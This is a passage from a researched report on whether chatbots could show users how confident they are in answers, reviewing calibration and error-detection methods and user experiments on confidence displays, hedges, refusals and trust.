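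The most favourable evidence comes from models judging other texts. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had four GPT models rate machine-written summaries and compared their scores with experts' ratings. Hsiao tested two scoring methods. The first computed a score from the token probabilities of the possible ratings. For the second, verbalized confidence, Hsiao asked the model for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and in the fullest version also warned it that it had been overconfident before and told it to argue both sides. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, verbalized confidence agreed increasingly closely with the experts, while the probability-based score fluctuated. On the GPT-5 models, verbalized confidence also held up better on the more subjective questions.

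Judging a summary is a narrow task, since the model is given the source text and doesn't have to recall a fact. The comparison also measured agreement in ranking rather than calibration. Hsiao measured the calibration of verbalized confidence separately, mostly on whether a source supported a text. With the fullest prompt, the calibration error was 4.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.1 for GPT-5.4, so the newer model's percentages were less accurate. Across all ten models, the errors ranged from 3.3 to 13.5 points. These errors are much smaller than those in the Pinocchio test, but the two tests used different tasks and prompts, and neither resembles ordinary chat.

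### Training a detector

Other researchers train a separate system to predict errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They had Claude check these details against the web and label each one as supported or not. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and scores each token as the model generates it. A name or date gets the highest score of any token in it.

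For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for both token probabilities and semantic entropy. On short trivia questions, the probe reached 0.98 and token probabilities 0.81. Token probabilities, which need no extra computation, therefore lose more of their value than the probe does on long answers, the kind chatbots typically write.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. When it is set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, it catches about 70% of invented ones. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 200 are invented. The probe flags 140 of these and 80 genuine ones, so most flags are correct. If only 50 are invented, it flags 35 of them and 95 genuine ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. As models make fewer errors, a detector has to become more accurate to keep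 the same share of its flags correct.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. They made the model say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, but reducing errors meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers. A confidence display would be less drastic, since the user would still see the answer and a false alarm would only lead them to check it unnecessarily. The probes also miss errors that falsely connect real things, such as crediting a real author with somebody else's book. The labels were imperfect too, since in a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

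Pinocchio is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It doesn't need access to the other model's internals. On the 1,953 responses, its AUROC was 0.863, against 0.649 for the best competing method that needed only one pass over the full set. Removing words such as "maybe" from the answers hardly changed its performance, so it wasn't merely reacting to cautious language. A version a tenth of the size does almost as well.

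The headline figure is probably too high for a chatbot. Pinocchio also received labels identifying each question's benchmark and the model that answered it. Without these labels, which real users don't provide, its AUROC was 0.813. Its calibration error was 0.107 on the models it was trained on but 0.21 to 0.30 on four other models. A correction fitted to 100 marked answers from each of those four models reduced the error to between 0.05 and 0.08. A company releasing a new chatbot could easily mark 100 answers, though it would need many more to cover medicine, law, history and the other subjects its users ask about.

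### What the estimates cost

| Estimate | Extra computing per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.81 on short trivia, 0.71 on details in long answers (Obeso and colleagues) |
| Semantic entropy | Five to ten times the original answer | 0.81 on short trivia, 0.71 on details in long answers (Obeso and colleagues) |
| Best probe | Very little | 0.98 on short trivia, 0.90 on details in long answers (Obeso and colleagues) |
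| Verbalized confidence | A few tokens, or a paragraph if the model argues both sides | 0.61 on hard benchmarks (Hayes and colleagues) |
| Pinocchio | One pass of a small model | 0.86 on hard benchmarks (Hayes and colleagues) |

The first three rows come from the same test of Llama 3.3 70B, so they can be compared with each other. The last two come from a different, harder test.

Repeated sampling is the only method here whose running cost could explain why products leave it out. The small model in Mallappa's test wrote an average of 3,761 tokens per attempt at a competition problem, so ten more attempts would take over 37,000 tokens. To check a long answer such as a biography, Farquhar and colleagues split it into separate claims. For each claim, they wrote questions it would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. With ten claims and two questions per claim, that makes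 60 extra answers to generate and compare.

Probes and small external models need little compute to run, but building them takes work because someone has to collect thousands of answers and find out which are wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers and call their labelling process expensive. This is still a modest project for a company that spends heavily on training its models.

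### What a product could honestly display

Showing a percentage requires a more accurate signal than any other display does. It could work in a narrow product whose developer has plenty of marked answers to similar questions, as with the invoice readers. In a general chatbot, the percentage would be well calibrated on some subjects and far off on others, and users couldn't tell which, so the companies' innocent explanation is convincing here.

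The signal can be less accurate if the product uses it only to rank claims, without showing how likely each is to be wrong. A chatbot could mark the two or three names, dates or citations in a long answer that most deserve checking. An AUROC of 0.90 is good enough for that if the interface presents the marks as suggestions and not as detected errors.

For short factual questions, a coarse warning such as "low confidence, check this" also looks feasible. The developer would need answers marked right or wrong to choose the threshold, but a moderate calibration error matters less for a two-level label than for a percentage. The label would have to appear only on doubtful answers, because a "high confidence" label would also end up on popular falsehoods that the model repeats every time. Readers may still assume that anything unflagged has passed a check, even though the best probe misses about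 three in ten invented details.

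## Do confidence displays help people catch errors?

Confidence displays sometimes help people catch errors. In one experiment, colouring doubtful numbers in an AI's answers more than doubled the share of people who made the right choice on a question the AI tended to get wrong. In another, shading doubtful words led people to accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones. The results depend on how reliable the confidence signal is, what the display marks, and whether the user has a practical way to check the answer.

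Researchers look for two kinds of mistake, overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer) and underreliance (rejecting a right one). A warning that made people distrust every answer would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. A helpful display has to make people more sceptical of wrong answers than of right ones.

In most of the experiments, participants, usually paid online workers, see a question and an AI answer and then give their own answer. The researchers often choose the AI's answers so that half are wrong, which gives them enough errors to study. A current chatbot is probably wrong much less often on everyday questions, and this affects how useful a confidence display is. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how people react to signs of doubt than of how often today's models go wrong.

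### Coloured numbers in a search tool

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every comparison had a right answer. In the first experiment, with 90 people, some used an ordinary search engine and others an AI search tool running on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long and did about as well on the first four comparisons.

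The fifth comparison required the cargo space of the 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the seats folded down, but the model tended to give the figure with the seats up. On this comparison, 93% of the search-engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users. None of the AI users who got a wrong figure tried to refine the question or look up that figure again. As a group, they also rated their results about as reliable as the search-engine users rated theirs.

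In the second experiment, all 120 participants used the same kind of AI tool, and only the colouring varied. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red but not the green. On the 4Runner comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Most people in the plain-text group decided after one query, while most of those who saw colours made at least two.

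The colours didn't make people reject good answers. On the two easy comparisons, where the model's figures were mostly right, all three groups did about equally well. Participants rated the tool's reliability and the search experience slightly lower with colours, but the differences were not statistically significant.

However, conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the 4Runner. Low confidence therefore appeared mainly where the model was likely to be wrong, and asking again usually produced the right number. The display also coloured only the measurements, which were the facts people needed. In pilot tests, schemes with more than two colours had worked less well.

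So the experiment tested how people respond to a good signal when they can fix an error with one more query. It didn't test whether token probabilities are that good in ordinary use. Even with this help, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car.

The team ran the second experiment on GPT-3, an older model than the one in the first, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5.

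### Shaded words in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues got a very different result. They gave 192 people, mostly graduates and none with a medical job, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had answered each one, and half its answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information. The others saw one of three displays: words shaded according to their token probabilities, a bar with a single score for the whole answer, or a diagram of the reasoning. The diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The bar and the diagram both used verbalized confidence, but the team adjusted the diagram's scores.

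| Display | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 66.9% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

The differences in correct answers are small enough to be due to chance. The rise in agreement when words were shaded and the fall in web searches when the reasoning diagram was shown are statistically significant.

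Word shading increased agreement with right answers from about 83% to 89% and with wrong answers from about 52% to 57%. The AI was right exactly half the time, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the shading reassured people about specific parts of an answer. Readers may take the unmarked words as approved, even where the model is confidently wrong. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

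People who saw the reasoning diagram searched the web less and opened fewer links, though they didn't agree with the AI more often. They may have treated the scores as a check in themselves. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues explicitly assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified its answer. A display that replaces outside checking could leave users worse off than no display, because the scores come from the same model that made the mistake.

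The single score had the mildest effect. It lowered people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, but did not measurably change how often they agreed with the AI or checked its answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues give two likely reasons why no display improved accuracy. They deliberately did not select for good confidence scores, because they wanted to test the kind of overconfident signal that current systems produce. The questions were also hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported carefully checking answers with web searches and feeling very confident, but did no better than chance, getting only half of them right.

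### Which words to highlight

Token probabilities have the same problem in code as in prose. A model may assign similar probabilities to "total" and "sum" as a variable name, where the choice hardly matters, and then assign high probability to every token in a line that contains a bug.

In an early study of AI code completion, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlighting tokens by the model's own probability with highlighting tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. Spatharioti and colleagues report that highlighting likely edits was more effective. This method comes closer to estimating what programmers need to know, which is where they will have to change the code.

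Predicting edits requires more than the probabilities a model already produces, but a coding assistant's developer could collect the necessary data by recording which suggestions people keep and which they change. Chatbot companies have no equally convenient record for historical dates or medical claims, because users often read an answer and leave without correcting it. These companies would need labelled errors like those used to train the detectors for invented names and dates.

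The car experiment avoided this difficulty by colouring only measurements. Both experiments with shaded or coloured text used token probabilities, so the source of the signal alone can't explain why one helped and the other didn't. They differed in what they marked, how well the marks matched errors, and how easily people could get a better answer.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in the wording of its answers, without any change to the interface. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, again using eight hard medical questions and an AI that answered four correctly. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023.

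One group answered questions without AI, and a second saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a third group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the fourth, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

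Most of the benefit came on questions the AI got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges answered 47.8% of these correctly, compared with 33.0% without hedges. On questions the AI got right, accuracy was around 90% with or without hedges.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no clue to whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped, partly because they led people to check answers themselves. When people saw a first-person hedge, 34% said they had searched the internet, compared with 23% when the same system gave an unhedged answer. But they were nearly as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that occasional hedges made them more careful with the system in general.

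General caution helps when a system is wrong half the time. People with no AI got 74.2% of their answers right, slightly more than any group that had it, and they took less time. First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by having an unreliable assistant.

The hedges also had a cost for whoever owns the assistant. People's stated intention to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, while the impersonal version scored 3.36. The wording that protected users best was therefore the one that made them least keen to come back. (Whether this holds more widely is a matter for "Do people trust or use a product less when it shows doubt?")

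Some tests of hedging have been less favourable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

### What readers infer from fluent text

People judge how reliable an answer is even when it has no hedge or score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgments with the models' own probabilities in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their experiments, 301 Americans read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

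People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and they were worse than the models' internal probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations left out. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

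The second experiment added wording for low, medium or high confidence and varied the length of the explanations. For example, one low-confidence version was "I am not sure the answer is A" (UC Irvine, 2025). When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated the model's accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues measured the model's internal confidence as the probability of the chosen letter compared with the other letters. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer and computed the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false". A company could do the same and show users the result as a phrase instead of a number.

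This is the most direct evidence that withholding a model's confidence leaves people with a false impression. But the main result is about people's estimates, and people with better estimates may still not check an answer or find the right one. The researchers also chose questions with a wide spread of confidence levels, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers might overestimate less with a model that is usually right.

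Matching words to probabilities is also hard because people don't give a phrase a fixed meaning. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play trivia games with AI agents. Players saw only the opening of an agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for choosing to look it up.

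Players relied less on a moderately confident phrase from an agent that usually sounded certain than on the same phrase from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied more on answers to questions involving calculation than on answers about subjects such as law, even when the confidence phrases were the same. Opening with "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance by almost 3%, though a greeting is no evidence of accuracy. A company would therefore have to test its wording in its own product, with its own model's usual tone.

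### Highlighting against a plain warning

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a signal specific to each answer did not help more than a static disclaimer on one task, although it ought to. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in the jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again.

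One group got plain advice. A second got advice that always ended with a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third saw tokens highlighted in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. A fourth got an "implicit answer", which argued for an option without naming it, so people in that group had to work out the conclusion themselves.

The percentages below are for the logic questions and cover only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

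| Type of advice | Followed the advice when it was right | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. On the bean-counting task, none of the aids improved that balance. Accuracy after advice did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

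On the logic questions, highlighting also raised people's confidence in their final answers more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. People rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

A fixed disclaimer costs almost nothing, and here it did better than token highlighting. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on a chatbot tutor's incorrect advice. Both results weaken the argument that companies rely on disclaimers because they don't work.

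But a reminder at the end of each answer is more noticeable than a small line under the chat window, and each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore such messages over time. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day would see the same reminder thousands of times a year.

The highlighting also had little chance to help. GPT-4o wrote both right and wrong advice for the same logic question, and the colours marked uncertain words throughout its argument. These marks may have been a poor guide to whether the conclusion was right. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so anyone who saw a doubtful passage could only think harder about it.

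Explanations, another common aid, have a similar record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones.

### Why the results conflict

Whether confidence scores help depends on how well calibrated they are. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI adviser, and well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024) found that miscalibrated scores made people worse at judging when to rely on an AI, and that people had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. That difficulty supports the position of companies that refuse to show a percentage they can't vouch for.

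People may learn more from an AI's results than from its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that Rechkemmer and Yin found an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. However, chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. Someone who hears a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can see the next day whether it rained, but someone who sees "70%" beside a historical date in a chatbot's answer usually gets no such check.

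An accurate warning can also fail to help if the person can't act on it. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the same paper, confidence information did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The medical questions were similarly hard for people without training, even with Google open. The car shoppers, by contrast, only needed to ask for one measurement again.

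The effect of a confidence display also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and the usual study design, in which it is wrong half the time, understates the harm a display can do. Suppose someone disagrees with an AI 100 times and behaves as people did on the LSAT questions. If the AI is right in 50 of those cases, the person makes the right decision about its advice 55 times with plain advice and 57 times with highlighting. If the AI is right in 90 of them, the person decides correctly 64 times with plain advice but only 53 times with highlighting.

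This calculation treats the measured percentages as exact, although the drop in following good advice may have been due to chance. It also assumes that highlighting discourages people from following advice equally whether the model is good or bad. A better model should trigger fewer highlights, and a well-designed display would not highlight most of its correct answers. In the car experiment, where highlights and errors mostly coincided, people did no worse on the easy comparisons.

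### Does leaving confidence out harm users?

Fluent wrong answers harm people who rely on them. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. It is harder to show that a missing confidence display causes this harm, because that depends on what the company could have shown instead.

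These experiments give little reason to think users would benefit from having every uncertain word shaded. Shading increased agreement with wrong answers in one study and made people less willing to follow advice in another, without improving accuracy in either. This evidence gives companies a defensible reason not to show raw token probabilities.

The same evidence gives less support for showing nothing. Marking a few checkable facts helped when the confidence signal was good and a second query could fix the error. Readers were also better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence. A chatbot that marked a doubtful date and offered to search for it would come close to meeting those conditions. If a company has a good enough signal and doesn't show it, some users will probably accept errors they could have caught.

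Microsoft researchers produced some of the best results for confidence displays. All four people who wrote the car study worked at Microsoft Research, and four of the five who wrote the hedging study worked at Microsoft. So although Microsoft 365 Copilot relies on disclaimers and source links, someone at the company knew that signs of doubt could help, at least under some conditions.

That doesn't establish a commercial motive. Kim and colleagues caution against generalizing too far, advise companies to test the wording on users before release, and ask regulators to avoid blanket requirements until there is more research. A product team could read both papers and reasonably conclude it didn't yet have a display worth launching.

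The experiments also leave out much of ordinary chatbot use, because Kim, Spatharioti, Bo and Villavicencio's teams each tested people in a single session, on questions the researchers had chosen. People asking about their own symptoms or money may check more carefully, while people who use a chatbot every day may stop noticing any mark it shows. To find out, someone would have to give some users a confidence display for several weeks and measure whether they check the marked claims and catch more errors. Chatbot companies are best placed to run that test because they already have the users and can see which links people open.

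## Do people trust or use a product less when it shows doubt?

In short experiments, showing a chatbot's confidence reduces users' trust little or not at all. Refusals annoy people more, and hedges such as "I'm not sure" can make them less willing to use the chatbot again. But no published study appears to have followed users of a real chatbot long enough to see whether signs of doubt make them leave. The most common commercial explanation for leaving out confidence displays is therefore still largely untested.

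### The 30% argument

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that models make things up partly because training and tests reward guessing. They proposed changing how the main tests are scored so that models are no longer penalized for saying "I don't know" when they are unsure. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, replied that this fix would destroy the product. Xing argued that users would soon leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Estimating confidence would also take more computing, so Xing saw little economic reason for companies to fix the problem. This was a prediction, but the headline of Tangermann's article about it, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, made it sound like a research result.

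Xing attributed the 30% to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, but the paper contains no estimate of how often a chatbot would have to decline to answer. The closest is a hypothetical example about birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper's only mention of 30% is a remark that no model had yet scored 30% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

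How often a model declines depends on what people ask and how much confidence the developer requires before it answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. That is two percentage points fewer right answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones, which many users might consider a good trade. Everyday questions are probably much easier, so the 52% predicts how often a model would decline in ordinary use no better than Xing's 30% does.

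Xing's argument is also about a chatbot that withholds answers. A confidence display keeps the answer and marks the doubtful part, so people could hate refusals and still accept a date coloured to show doubt. The point about computing costs also doesn't apply to token probabilities.

### How people react to refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing Xing's prediction. In the study, 599 Americans each rated 18 responses on subjects such as health, law and finance, in an interface that imitated a live chat. The system answered every question for one group and declined two or four of the 18 (11% or 22%) for the others, sometimes with a short reason. Half of the answers it gave were wrong.

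On a five-point scale, people rated refusals about 1.9 points lower than answers, but rated right answers only about 0.75 points higher than wrong ones. They preferred even wrong answers to refusals, although they recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate than the right ones. Giving a short reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

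Despite this annoyance, participants' overall ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even when the system had declined 22% of the questions. They rated the system at the end on 13 items, including how trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it in future.

Still, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale, because only 121 people were in the group that saw no refusals. A difference of that size might matter commercially to a company with hundreds of millions of users. People with a high need for definite answers did react more strongly, rating the systems that refused 0.41 points lower than the one that always answered.

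People also didn't rate the system's other answers as any more accurate when it had declined some questions. They were right, because Nahar and colleagues had assigned the refusals without regard to how reliable the system was on each question, and half the remaining answers were wrong in every group. A chatbot that declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong would make fewer errors, and regular users might notice.

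Participants also had unusually little reason to rate the system lower for wrong answers. They rated it before anyone told them which answers were wrong, and they had no personal use for the information. Someone who is fined after following a wrong answer about a tax deadline may come to prefer a system that declines to answer.

### What people say they want

Warren and colleagues studied confidence displays in research done largely at Meta. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29. All eight said it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a word such as "high".

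However, they didn't agree on what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

A survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month then asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was *not* confident. The demand was highest where mistakes can do the most damage:

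| Topic | Rated it important |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial decisions | 72% |
| Everyday information, such as recipes or trip planning | 59% |
| Relationship and family advice | 58% |
| Role-play, entertainment or games | 42% |

About four in five of these users said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, if only rarely. Most of them therefore already knew that chatbots make mistakes, so marking an answer as doubtful would not destroy a belief that the product is always right.

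People's habits suggest weaker demand for confidence ratings than you would expect from how important they say the feature is. Of seven ways to check an answer, asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the two least common. Looking online and reading the AI's sources were among the most common. But people may not think to ask for a rating, or may doubt the number they would get, so the survey doesn't measure how many would use a display that was already on the screen.

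### Six versions of an answer

The main experiment had 5,151 participants, again Americans who regularly used AI. Each saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. The screenshots came in six versions:

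| Version | What accompanied the answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Label | High or low confidence, in text below the answer |
| Bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Sources | Icons of the sources |
| Sources and wording | Source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence |

Participants first rated the answer and the chatbot without knowing whether the answer was right. None of the five displays significantly lowered trust compared with the plain version. Labels and sources scored highest and percentages lowest, but the gaps between them were only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The type of display accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust.

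These averages combine high- and low-confidence displays, so a gain from one could hide a loss from the other. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and answers marked low confidence at 3.62. A low-confidence mark may therefore have made the chatbot look slightly worse than no mark, but the difference is too small to suggest that users would stop using it.

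After participants learned whether the answer was right, the displays no longer affected their trust. Trust was nearly two standard deviations higher when the chatbot had been right than when it had been wrong.

Warren and colleagues then asked people how willing they were to use the chatbot and to recommend it, the two questions closest to what a company wants to know. Willingness to use it averaged 3.58 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. Willingness to recommend it averaged 3.32 and 1.60. The type of display had no significant effect on either. But people responded only after learning whether the chatbot's answer was right, so the results don't show how a "low confidence" label affects someone who never finds out.

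The experiment was also very different from daily use. People looked at one screenshot, did not have to act on it, and reported their own attitudes. This can't show whether someone who sees "low confidence" for the fifth time in a day would be tired of the product or would have learned that the warnings save time.

### When the wording matters

The hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues best supports the commercial worry, since people were less willing to use the system again when some of its answers began with "I'm not sure, but". *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which reviews research on what people want from AI assistants, adds that participants did not judge the system less honest or less competent.

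A hedge at the start of an answer had more effect than a label below it, perhaps because the hedge is harder to ignore. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear, but", did not significantly change people's confidence in the answers or their willingness to act on them. A company worried about losing users could therefore soften the warning instead of dropping it, although a softer warning would protect users less.

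Neither experiment fairly tested whether signs of doubt can increase trust, because the signs didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Kim's team placed the hedges at random, and Warren's team put high- and low-confidence displays on right and wrong answers alike. In a study by Do and colleagues that Warren's team cites, highlighting parts of an answer according to their factuality made the answer easier to check and increased trust compared with plain text.

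### The price of a confident mistake

For a company, the most useful result of Warren's experiment may be how trust changed when people learned whether an answer was right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues report that it fell more sharply when a confident display had accompanied a wrong answer than when a cautious display had accompanied a right one. They suggest that chatbots should lean towards caution.

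The interview results were similar. Participants found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while they saw high confidence in a wrong answer as a serious failure. One said of such a failure, "I would probably not use AI again."

However, part of the larger fall may be because high-confidence answers made a better first impression, so trust had further to fall when they turned out to be wrong. The reported changes don't show that people ended up trusting these chatbots less than the cautious ones.

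Even so, the asymmetry is a reason to be wary of "high confidence" labels. Suppose a chatbot puts one on 900 of every 1,000 answers, and 95% of those are right. Then 45 wrong answers would carry the label. If the chatbot marked only the 100 doubtful answers instead, those 45 would still be wrong, but they wouldn't be labelled as especially reliable. The fear of being shown to be wrong is therefore a better argument against labelling every answer than against warning people about the weakest ones.

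The penalty for a confident mistake also depends on the user discovering it. In Warren's experiment, the researchers told all the participants about the mistakes. Users of a real chatbot miss many errors but see every sign of doubt. A company that cared only about appearances could therefore do better by showing no confidence information, even if its users would benefit from it.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and received false information, in one case that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button to check it, which only some of them were required to use.

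The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half of those given the option clicked it. Some of them may have been suspicious already, but the pattern is still a problem for the companies, because a tool that exposes mistakes lowers trust whenever the chatbot is wrong, while a general warning does them little harm. Users need that loss of trust so that they don't act on the wrong answer.

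### Numbers in the news

Scientists, officials and journalists also often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this expectation in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, and then on the BBC News website.

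In the first experiment, people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, while stating the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with a statement in words (0.21). People reacted to migration figures in much the same way whatever they thought about immigration.

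The BBC test used a live article about unemployment in October 2019. Each reader saw that the rate had risen to either "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 readers answered a short survey. Those who saw the range noticed that the figure was less certain, but their trust in the number, the statisticians and the journalist was no lower. This is closer to a product test than anything available for chatbots, though it measured readers' opinions and didn't track whether they came back.

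Later studies mostly found the same. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. *Why Bother Me Again?* summarizes an earlier experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke, in which disclosing uncertainty in science news also had no overall effect.

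Even if showing doubt has no effect on trust on average, some people may trust the source more and others less. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A chatbot company that showed doubt could lose some of the second group even if the first group liked the product more.

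These results carry over to chatbots only in part. "Between 3.7% and 4.1%" is still a usable answer because the truth is probably close to 3.9%, but "50% confident" beside a bridge's opening date means the date may be wrong. This may be why numbers did well in the news experiments, while percentages earned the least trust in Warren's. Chatbot users can also switch to another chatbot that sounds more certain, whereas newspaper readers can't switch to another statistics office.

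### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasts are a closer comparison in one respect, since people use them to make decisions. In experiments published in 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road-maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some got only a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and others also got an estimate of its uncertainty.

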